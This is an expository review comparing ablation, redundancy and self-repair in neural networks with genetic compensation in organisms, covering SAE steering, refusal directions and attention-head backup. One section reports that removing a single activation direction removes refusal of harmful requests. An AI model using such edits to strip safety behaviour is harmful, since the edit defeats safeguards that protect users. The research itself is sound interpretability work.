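Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested eight groups of three SAE features from this model. In seven of the groups, all three features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov ablated each feature alone, each pair, and all three together on 200 cells, and measured the effects on SAE features in a later layer.

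Removing features together had, on average, about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each one alone for pairs, and 0.59 times for triples. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 94.1% were less than additive and 0.14% were more than additive. Once two features were gone, removing the third usually made little further difference.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is massively redundant, with each feature carrying a copy of the same information. But if each copy were enough on its own, ablating one feature would do little and ablating several together would do much more, giving a ratio above 1. Chen and colleagues saw this with OR connections in GPT-2 small. Ratios below 1 fit better with features that are jointly required, or with a first ablation that already brings the effect close to its limit. They could also come from features whose contributions partly overlap, which is redundancy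 only in a looser sense.

The measure itself may account for some of the result. In a related experiment in the same paper, Kendiukhov measured effects with Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. If the triple ablations used the same measure, with the standard deviation taken over the changes in individual cells, perfectly additive effects could still produce ratios below 1. When two features have equal, additive effects that vary independently from cell to cell, ablating both doubles the average change and multiplies the standard deviation by √2. The joint d is then √2 times each single d, and dividing it by the sum of the two single d's gives √2/2, or 0.71. For three features, the ratio is √3/3, or 0.58. Both are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59.

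The eighth group also gives reason to doubt that shared biology caused the low ratios, although one group is not much evidence. It mixed features for DNA repair with features for cell division, so they should have overlapped less than features from a single process. But its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for the other seven. The experiment measured later features, not Geneformer's predictions, so it does not show how many of these features the model could lose before its predictions got worse.

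### Three features and a ruined recipe

Suppressing several features together can also cause damage that does not appear when each is suppressed alone. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied how small chat models answer open questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B relied on a narrow vocabulary, and 81.7% of its answers contained at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality".

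Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked three SAE latents that were more active on these answers than on practical ones and labeled them philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder. The latents' directions were nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. They then subtracted a multiple of one or more of these directions at every token. They tested this on three open questions and three practical requests: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tire.

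Subtracting 500 times any one direction left the practical answers intact. Subtracting 500 times each of two directions left most recipes and tire instructions readable but always broke the engine explanation. Subtracting all three this way damaged every practical answer. The engine explanation repeated "high-pressure", and some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of their content.

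This looks like redundancy, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the features as individually substitutable but jointly necessary for writing text with real content. But the joint edit was also much larger. Three unit vectors with these cosines have a sum of length √(3 + 2 × (−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)), or about 1.91, so subtracting 500 of each moves the activation by about 955, nearly twice as far as a single edit.

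To tell the two explanations apart, they compared edits that distorted the activations by about the same amount. In the table, relative length is the edited activation's length divided by the original's length, and the cosine measures how much its direction changed. Placeholder answers contain invented codes. Lexical diversity is how varied an answer's wording is relative to unedited answers.

| Edit to Qwen | Relative length | Cosine | Placeholder answers | Lexical diversity |
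|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.65 |
| All three features, −500 each | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.65 |

All three edits did damage. At −1000, suppressing any one of the three features broke the engine explanation, so the single edits were harmless only at the lower strength. The joint edit differed mainly in how often it produced placeholders. It clearly produced them more often than the random directions did, but its 95% interval (4.8–18.7%) slightly overlaps the single feature's (0.2–6.0%).

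Another control used five sets of three unrelated features that were active on practical answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched each set to the original three for length and near-perpendicularity. None of the 360 answers contained placeholders, but 8.3–54.2% of the answers in each set were degenerate, meaning very short or stuck repeating a word or character, compared with 4.2% for the original three. So suppressing three features at this strength often ruins the text, whichever features they are. The original set differed in the kind of damage it did, but this comparison is slightly uneven because one of the two patterns that counted as a placeholder was "Vc." followed by a number, which is what the original set's recipes contained. If another set had produced its own characteristic nonsense, the count would have missed it.

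The edit also went far beyond a knockout, which would set the feature to zero. The philosophy feature's average activation was only 11.87 higher on open-question answers that used the narrow vocabulary than on practical answers. If its activations are in roughly the same units as the edit, subtracting 500 pushes it hundreds of units below zero, making the edit more like one of Muller's antimorphs. A ruined recipe is then poor evidence that writing recipes depends on the philosophy feature. Setting all three latents to zero would be a better test, and might well have no effect.

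The results from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same three practical requests most clearly illustrate why the size of the edit matters.

| Edit to Llama | Degenerate answers | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, −10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Three features, −10 each | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature, −17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions, −17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

The third row shows that one feature does about as much damage as the joint edit when the two edits are the same size, so the first two rows alone are not evidence that the features back each other up. Edit size does not explain the whole effect, though. Adding the directions instead reduced diversity to 0.42 for the joint edit, compared with 0.79 for a single feature at matched size. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, adding three features ruined 58.3% of practical answers, while adding random directions of the same total length ruined 1.7%.

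Together, the experiments are good evidence that edits along some directions do more damage than edits of the same size along random directions. The evidence that three features share a function is weaker, because it partly depends on the model, the sign of the edit and the definition of damage.

### A label that fits only one strength

A researcher has to decide what each feature does before asking whether one feature or several carry a behavior. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's second latent was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They tested the label by steering the latent while asking Qwen eight questions about itself, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength.

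| Multiple of the direction added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers almost vanished at −1000, but adding the direction removed them too. Someone who tested only −1000 would have missed this and concluded that the label was right. At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". If pushing a feature either way reduces a behavior, a drop under suppression is weak evidence that the feature normally produces it.

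Much of the change in Qwen was also general damage to the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, meaning they had no repeated phrases and a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The study's standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. Steering at −1000 removed almost all the disclaimers but left only 29.2% of answers intact. At −500, 89.6% were intact, but most still contained a disclaimer.

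Suppressing a feature in Gemma produced a cleaner change. Subtracting 200 times the feature's direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the variety of words hardly changed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches, but the only candidate turned out to be repetitive text. They do not estimate how common such switches are, because Qwen's writing usually broke down before its style could change.

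### Is refusal controlled by one direction?

Refusal is the most disputed case. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls it. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

The result has held up in at least one newer model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that removing one direction from Ai2's open model OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero. The model's moral judgment scores barely changed, at 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions.

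However, a behavior controlled by one direction may still depend on several sources of information. Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal in OLMo-3 depended mainly on a cue that the request was harmful, while refusal in a Llama model drew on broader moral content. In all four models studied, activations at the token just before the answer varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. If information from many sources has to pass through so few dimensions, one direction there could control refusal even though the earlier processing is distributed.

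In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that only one direction affects refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions that each affected refusal. Mixtures of these directions also affected it.

Two directions can be perpendicular and still depend on each other. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute from the edited activation, so they may write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between two perpendicular refusal directions. They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer studied.

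Several directions came close to meeting this standard. Removing any one of them reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did, although directions found later had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusal more than removing one, but each additional direction added less. This fits a distributed representation better than full redundancy, because removing a single fully redundant direction would have had no effect. It is also possible that different directions matter for different requests.

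Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that change refusal when edited, which leaves open whether the model ordinarily uses them. They showed that specially constructed text can reduce the activation along one of these directions, so the input can at least affect it. This does not show that the direction helps the model decide whether to refuse an ordinary request.

Joad and colleagues looked at a wider range of refusals in three models. Their 11 categories included harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, so they were related but distinct.

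Adding any of these directions had a similar effect on how often a model refused. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Some led to replies about not being human, and others to expressions of confusion or warnings about harm. At the strengths used for the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for refusal rates to differ. But Joad and colleagues report the same general pattern at lower strengths.

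Removing the directions revealed larger differences. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30–50% of requests in the other categories. On a separate pool of requests, removing the same direction reversed at most 14.1% of refusals in any of the three models, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Removing a direction based on all 11 categories reversed 69.5–87.1%. Among the SAE features, Joad and colleagues found a core set that many kinds of refusal share and others specific to particular topics or styles.

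Removing a single direction nearly eliminates refusal on some sets of harmful requests, so that direction has a strong causal effect. This result does not show that every refusal has the same mechanism, or that earlier layers use a single feature to decide. Critics of the single-direction account can point out that other directions also affect refusal and that some kinds of refusal survive the removal of the safety direction. In the three models Joad and colleagues studied, no direction from a single category eliminated refusal in all categories. But the broad effect of the mixed direction suggests a large common component, and steering and removal experiments have not shown that the models use several independent mechanisms on ordinary requests.

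For other behaviors too, a feature that can be used to control the behavior may not be the only route to it. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behavior can often be recovered while its features stay clamped. One objection is that an addition optimized to bring a behavior back may create a new route to it instead of revealing one the model already had.

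## How do organisms and models compensate for a missing part?

A behavior can also survive the loss of a part because organisms and models sometimes make up for the loss themselves. They may have spare capacity before the edit, which is called redundancy, or other parts may change because of the edit, which is called compensation. According to El-Brolosy and Stainier, researchers first reported compensation for a knocked-out gene in 1969, in yeast. It became disputed in the 2010s, when zebrafish researchers became able to mutate chosen genes and found that many mutants lacked the defects that morpholinos had caused.

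### Healthy mutants and damaged knockdowns

Cells that line blood vessels release the protein made from the gene *egfl7*. *Genotype to Phenotype* associates *egfl7* with cell growth and movement as vessels form. Zebrafish embryos developed severe vascular defects when researchers knocked down the gene with a morpholino, but embryos with a mutation in it formed working vessels and grew into fertile adults.

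In 2015, Kok and colleagues compared morpholinos with mutations for more than 20 genes. According to *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*, about 80% of the defects in the morpholino-treated embryos did not appear in the mutants. This suggested that morpholinos caused widespread off-target damage, which was plausible because Robu and colleagues had already shown that many of them kill neural cells.

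Some of the misleading knockdowns had passed a strong control. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, found that fish with a disabled *pak4* gene looked normal and bred. In their earlier work, a morpholino against *pak4* had caused defects, and adding *pak4* RNA had corrected them. They ruled out several explanations, including a duplicate of the gene, and concluded that the morpholino results were misleading. But if the mutants compensated for the lost gene, they would look healthy even if the knockdown defects were real and *pak4* RNA could correct them.

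Also in 2015, Rossi and colleagues tested the explanations for *egfl7* against each other by injecting the morpholino into embryos that already had the mutation. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* (Rossi and Kontarakis, 2021) reports that the mutants resisted it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Normal embryo with morpholino | Mutant | Mutant with morpholino |
|---|---|---|---|
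| The morpholino does off-target damage | Defects | Healthy | Defects |
| The mutation leaves some working protein | Defects | Healthy | Defects |
| A redundant gene already does the same work | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| The mutant compensates | Defects | Healthy | Healthy |
| *Observed* | Defects | Healthy | Resistant |

Lin and colleagues used the same design to test the cancer drug OTS167 and got the opposite result. Cells without MELK, the drug's intended target, were just as sensitive to OTS167, so the drug must have worked through something else. Fish without working *egfl7* resisted the morpholino, so most of its effect on normal embryos must have come from the loss of *egfl7*.

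Rossi and colleagues then found that several related genes were more active in the mutants than in the knockdown embryos (*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes the comparison). These included the *Emilin* genes, which, like *egfl7*, contribute to the material around cells. Giving normal embryos some of these genes' products partly protected them from the morpholino, which is better evidence of compensation than the increased activity alone.

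Researchers have since found similar cases. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports that fish with a mutated *tmem33* gene also develop normally, and that the morpholino against that gene stunted arteries less in these mutants than in normal embryos. Knocking down another gene, *nid1a*, shortens the body, but mutating it does not. To remove the suspected compensation, researchers knocked down two related genes that were more active in the *nid1a* mutants, and the mutants then developed short bodies.

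Compensation does not explain every healthy mutant. Rossi and Kontarakis note that many zebrafish papers attribute mild defects to it but only some test for it. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020) developed a more direct check on the morpholino in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, which complements the standards published earlier by Stainier and colleagues. They alter the morpholino's binding site in a part of the gene that does not code for protein. The gene should still work, but the morpholino can no longer block it, so any defect the morpholino still causes is off-target.

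### Decay of the faulty RNA as the trigger

The *egfl7* mutants did not raise the related genes because they lacked the protein, since the knockdown embryos lacked it too. The response, called transcriptional adaptation, starts with the faulty messenger RNA. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, propose that it works like this:

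1. A mutation puts a stop signal too early in a gene, and the cell copies the mistake into messenger RNA.
2. When the cell tries to translate this RNA into protein, its quality-control system detects the early stop signal and breaks the RNA down.
3. A protein called ILF3 binds to some of the fragments and enters the nucleus with them.
4. The fragments pair with matching RNA at genes whose sequences resemble that of the mutated gene.
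5. ILF3 attracts other proteins there, which make the cell copy those genes more actively.

A cell that has lost the whole gene makes no faulty RNA to trigger compensation. Fish or cells with a complete deletion can therefore have worse defects than ones with a small mutation in the same gene.

In *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025) separated the loss of the RNA from the loss of the protein. They worked with two related mouse genes for the protein actin, *Actg1* and *Actg2*. One method used Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA but not DNA.

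| Change to *Actg1* | Does the cell break down *Actg1* RNA? | ACTG1 protein | Activity of *Actg2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop signal | Yes | Lost | Large rise |
| Deletion of almost the whole gene | No, it makes almost none | Lost | Much smaller rise |
| Cutting the RNA with Cas13d | Yes | No measurable change after 14 hours | Rise |

*Actg2* rose when the protein was still present and hardly rose when the gene was gone. Xie and colleagues confirmed the role of decay by adding to *Actg1* a short RNA sequence that cuts itself. This lowered *Actg1* RNA by 53.3% in one cell line and 92.8% in another, and *Actg2* rose more in the second. When a single-base change stopped the insert from cutting, *Actg1* RNA stayed at its normal level.

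A rival theory is that the faulty RNA triggers compensation while still intact, with the help of a protein called Upf3a. Xie and colleagues' results favor decay as the trigger, because the RNA they cut had no early stop signal. They acknowledge that cutting RNA artificially may produce a similar response rather than the same one.

The evidence for ILF3 comes from a screen in which El-Brolosy and colleagues knocked out genes across the mouse genome, one per cell. The cells had one faulty and one working copy of *Actg1*, so they still made the protein. Losing ILF3 lowered *Actg2* expression more than losing any other RNA-binding protein did, and only in cells with the faulty copy. The faulty copy's RNA still decayed without ILF3, so ILF3 must act after decay.

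They also traced the signal to a stretch of 75 bases in *Actg1* RNA. Deleting this stretch from the faulty gene greatly reduced the response. Putting an RNA copy of the stretch into normal cells raised *Actg2* expression, but only if the cells had ILF3. Part of the stretch matches *Actg2* perfectly, and altering three or four bases there abolished the effect. Attaching ILF3 artificially to RNA at the *Actg2* gene also raised *Actg2* expression. In these cells, ILF3 therefore passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

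To look for the response in more genes, El-Brolosy and colleagues compared two ways of disabling a gene in human leukemia cells. Standard CRISPR cuts the DNA, which usually leaves the gene producing faulty RNA. CRISPR interference blocks the cell from copying the gene, which leaves little RNA to break down. Both methods remove the protein, so if another gene's activity rises only after cutting, it is probably responding to the faulty RNA.

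For 84 disabled genes, El-Brolosy and colleagues found 754 cases in which another gene's expression rose at least 1.5-fold after cutting and at least 1.5 times as much as after interference. Removing ILF3 lowered the expression of most of these responding genes. But in another 2,559 cases, a gene's expression rose more after interference, so a difference between the methods is weak evidence by itself. They treat the 754 cases as candidates, and confirmed all five that they checked individually.

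### Other triggers, and cases with no response

Some compensation does depend on losing the protein. Mice without dystrophin, a protein that stabilizes muscle cells, make more of a related protein called utrophin and have milder symptoms than people with the equivalent disease. Rossi and Kontarakis explain that signals from the damaged cell membrane raise utrophin levels. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* describes another exception to the RNA-decay model, in mouse embryos.

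Transcriptional adaptation can also depend on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human cells that were starting to become neurons, but not in more mature ones or in the brains of adult zebrafish.

Wild yeast shows little sign of transcriptional adaptation. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, studied 282 strains with a total of 2,863 mutations expected to cut a protein short. The yeast broke down the faulty RNA, as transcriptional adaptation requires, but the healthy copies of the same genes were, if anything, slightly less active than in other strains, and so were related genes. Among the quarter of genes with the steadiest activity, healthy copies were more active than expected, but only by 2.7%.

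Each mutation affected only one of the gene's two copies, so the yeast had less need to compensate. This is only part of the explanation, because RNA decay, rather than need, is supposed to trigger compensation. Marszałek and colleagues suggest that yeast may lack the machinery to compensate this way. It has no ILF3, and it breaks RNA down one base at a time from the end, which may leave no stable fragments to carry the signal.

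Yeast can still compensate in other ways. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of 202 pairs of related yeast genes. In just over 10% of the pairs, deleting one gene raised the level of the other's protein, and only in conditions where the cell needed it.

The response to a missing gene can also add to the damage. Venkatesh and colleagues compared protein levels in 930 human tumors, many of which had lost one copy of various genes. Losing a copy was associated with more of a related protein in 603 of 5,128 pairs (12%) and less of it in 532 (10%). They call the decrease collateral loss. It may occur because two proteins stabilize each other by binding together, so losing one leaves the other more likely to break down. In that case, the damage after a knockout overstates what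 the missing protein did by itself.

### Self-repair in language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues were the first to find something similar in a language model, while studying how GPT-2 small performs the name-completion task described earlier, in which Mary gives something to John. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "John" to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads that had contributed little, which became known as backup heads, began to copy the name.

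Measuring self-repair takes two numbers. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can calculate how much it adds to the logit of the correct token if nothing else changes. This is its direct effect. They then ablate the component, let the later layers respond, and see how far the logit actually falls. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

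self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes this contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.6. Self-repair is the difference, −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so later parts of the model made up for 70% of the loss.

The result is a net figure that combines compensation with any losses in later components. If the head also helped later components add another 0.5 logits, the ablation should have removed 2.5, and the real compensation was 1.9. Self-repair is negative when later components do worse without the head and nothing compensates. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it resembles collateral loss in tumors.

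In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*). They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. When they ablated layers near the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

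Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found a related ability to recover from damaged inputs. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, and one still gave the right answer about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. They distinguish this from repair after an ablation, but it also arose without any training on damage.

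### When nothing takes over

The same measurements can arise whether or not another component takes over the missing one's work, so the word "repair" can be misleading. In the table, a head adds 2.0 logits in both models. In the second model, later neurons respond to the head by subtracting 1.4 logits, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure.

| Model | Head | Later parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
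| Backup, unedited | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Erasure, unedited | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the head lowers the output by 0.6 logits in both models, and the formula gives 1.4 logits of self-repair in both. That 0.6 drop greatly understates what the head does in the backup model, but it is accurate in the erasure model, where the head added only 0.6 on balance. Calling the head 70% repaired is therefore ambiguous until researchers find out which later parts changed and how. McGrath and colleagues' model showed both backup and reduced erasure. Most of the response to ablating layer 23 came from reduced erasure, while attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was ablated.

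*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced one kind of erasure to particular heads in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. A later head responds to this prediction by attending to "love" in the prompt and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

In the name-completion task, two heads like this lower the logit for "John" because the name movers have predicted it. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the two heads suppress "John" less. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the task, even though neither head copies the name.

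Backup heads contribute to the rest of the compensation. They attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and more when the name movers are gone. To test whether the backup heads were responding to the predicted name itself, McDougall and colleagues removed that signal from the heads' input. Most of the heads hardly changed, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output.

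Rushing and Nanda doubt that backup heads exist only as a reserve, since these heads also copy names in ordinary text. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream carries a signal that a name needs copying, and the first suitable head acts on the signal and cancels it. If researchers remove that head, the signal stays and a later head acts on it. Rushing and Nanda call the broader idea the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves on the current guess. They also note, as evidence against it, that some heads for basic copying tasks do not seem to have backups.

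### Repair by normalization

Some self-repair comes from the model's final normalization. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains in the stream becomes larger.

If nothing else comes after the head, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by:

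change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets 58% of the 0.5 loss, although no component has changed its behavior. If S/S' is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.225, so removing a head that helps the correct answer appears to improve the logit.

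Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M. They examined a head in the last layer, where only normalization can respond to the head's removal. Setting the head to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it. Across several models, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalization made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because self-repair varies widely.

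Even for the same head, self-repair varied from token to token, from almost none to more than the original loss, so researchers cannot correct an ablation result by adding back a standard percentage. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so changed with the prompt. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

### Restarting an answer under steering

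A model that writes long answers can also respond to an edit through the text it generates. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward an irrelevant topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a latent for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting. While the steering was still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

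Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and restarting improved 3.8% of all the steered answers. For the four smaller models, restarting improved less than 1% of steered answers. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers, and set them to zero. Restarts fell by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and so did successful restarts, from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random latents with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 latents therefore contribute to the behavior, but most restarts still occurred without them. The remaining restarts could come from other features that already supported them or from self-repair after the ablation.

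The model may not need to detect the steering to correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its answer, the copy corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, so reading the text was sometimes enough to prompt a restart. Reading the text does not fully explain how the model stayed on topic afterward. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text of the same length, and 54.5 after the correction in the original answers.

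These experiments add a distracting feature rather than suppress one, so they do not show that models restart when a feature is missing. They do show that an edit's effect can change during an answer. A model without its hedging feature might state a doubtful date as fact, read what it has written and then add a correction. A researcher who scored only the first sentence would miss the correction.

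### Effects on the interpretation of a suppression result

When other parts of a model can compensate for a suppressed feature, a lack of change in behavior is weaker evidence that the feature is unimportant. For example, removing Che and Li's direction from Llama hardly reduced abstention, although adding it had a large effect. Either self-repair or redundancy could produce this pattern. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing what later components contribute before and after the removal, since only self-repair requires those contributions to change.

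Even when suppression visibly changes a behavior, the change may understate how much the suppressed latent contributes. Suppose one latent adds 2.0 logits in favor of hedging and backups restore 70% of the loss, while another adds 1.0 and has no backup. Ablating the first removes only 0.6 logits and ablating the second removes 1.0, so the less important latent looks more important. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable when researchers only want to find the main components, because a few usually matter far more than the rest. It is a bigger problem for components near the cutoff for inclusion.

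In the invented hedging experiment, 10% of answers still contained a hedge after suppression. Concluding that the unedited model had a second route to hedging assumes that the edit did not change the other conditions that can produce hedging, which Mackie calls Z. Compensation is a change in Z, so the second route may not operate until someone removes the first.

The response to an edit can also cause a change that the researcher attributes to the missing part. When Xie and colleagues cut *Actg1* RNA, *Actg2* rose, although the amount of ACTG1 protein had not measurably changed. Someone who had not measured the protein might have concluded that ACTG1 normally suppresses *Actg2*. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct answer's logit, which could easily have led a researcher to conclude that the head normally lowers it. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding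 zero ablation or holding the normalization factor at its unedited value. If an effect disappears when the factor is fixed, it came from rescaling.

### Where the genetic comparison breaks down

Self-repair in a model happens within a single run, as soon as the later layers receive the edited activations. A suppressed model can therefore compensate, even though suppression is more like a knockdown than a knockout, and knockdown zebrafish often lack the compensation that mutants have.

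Organisms and models also compensate differently. A mutant fish develops without the gene from the start, and its cells change how actively they use other genes. A model's weights stay fixed during a run, so its later layers apply the same calculations to a different input. Cells evolved machinery to break down faulty RNA, but a model never encounters an ablation in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break parts of a network and so favor networks that are robust to such damage. The normalization effect follows from the arithmetic, so it needs no such explanation.

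Interpretability researchers can measure an attention head's direct effect separately from the model's response to losing it. They can rerun the same input, record every later component, and hold any of them at its unedited value. Geneticists don't have this advantage because they can't hold the rest of an organism fixed while removing one gene.

The closest equivalent of a mutant fish is a model that researchers retrain with the feature disabled throughout. If the retrained model still hedged, that would show that a model can learn another way to hedge, but not that the original model had one. Similarly, the *egfl7* mutants show that a fish can develop without the gene, while the knockdown shows that a normal embryo depends on it.

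## What if the feature serves many behaviors?

Some genes affect many traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Disabling one of these genes changes more than the trait a researcher set out to study. The extra changes are easy to mistake for off-target effects, but they occur even when the edit alters only the intended gene. A feature in a language model can be pleiotropic too. For example, the hedging latent would be pleiotropic if it also contributed to refusals and requests for clarification.

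### One function or several

Yeast cells without the gene *URE2* are larger than normal, tolerate stress poorly, have shorter chromosome ends and do not recycle their own parts properly. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* uses this example to explain that losing a protein can have several effects either because the protein has several separate molecular functions or because several processes depend on a single function.

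The inherited disease phenylketonuria is the standard example of one function with many consequences. People with the disease lack a working form of an enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. According to *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, the results include intellectual disability, eczema and pigmentation problems. Without the enzyme, phenylalanine builds up and harms the developing brain, and the body has less tyrosine to make the pigment melanin. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the harm to the brain, even though the gene for the enzyme is still broken.

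The number of effects therefore depends on what a researcher counts. *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* uses "molecular gene pleiotropy" to mean the number of functions a gene and its products have, such as the number of reactions an enzyme catalyzes. Under this definition, the reaction lost in phenylketonuria counts as one function, no matter how many symptoms its loss causes.

A feature can also have one function that affects many behaviors. If the hedging latent carries an estimate of uncertainty, later layers may use that estimate to hedge, ask for clarification and refuse. To test this, a researcher can zero the latent and then restore one later component to its unedited value. If this brings back both hedging and requests for clarification, the two behaviors probably depend on the same causal chain. If it brings back only one, the test is inconclusive, because a single estimate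 could reach the two behaviors by different routes.

### Losing an ability that the behavior needs

Suppose a researcher disables a gene in mice, and they stop reaching the exit of a maze they had learned. The gene may be needed for memory, or the mice may be too ill to run, in which case they would fail whether or not they remembered the route. To help tell these apart, the researcher can add a second maze that requires just as much running but has a visible exit. If the mice find the visible exit but miss the hidden one, a memory problem is more likely.

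Similarly, a language model needs general abilities to hedge, such as writing fluent text, following instructions and keeping track of the question. An edit that removes any of these can remove the hedges too. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered models often lost track of the user's prompt, and their answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 with prompting instead of steering. For example, a model that no longer addresses a question about a birth date has no uncertain date to hedge.

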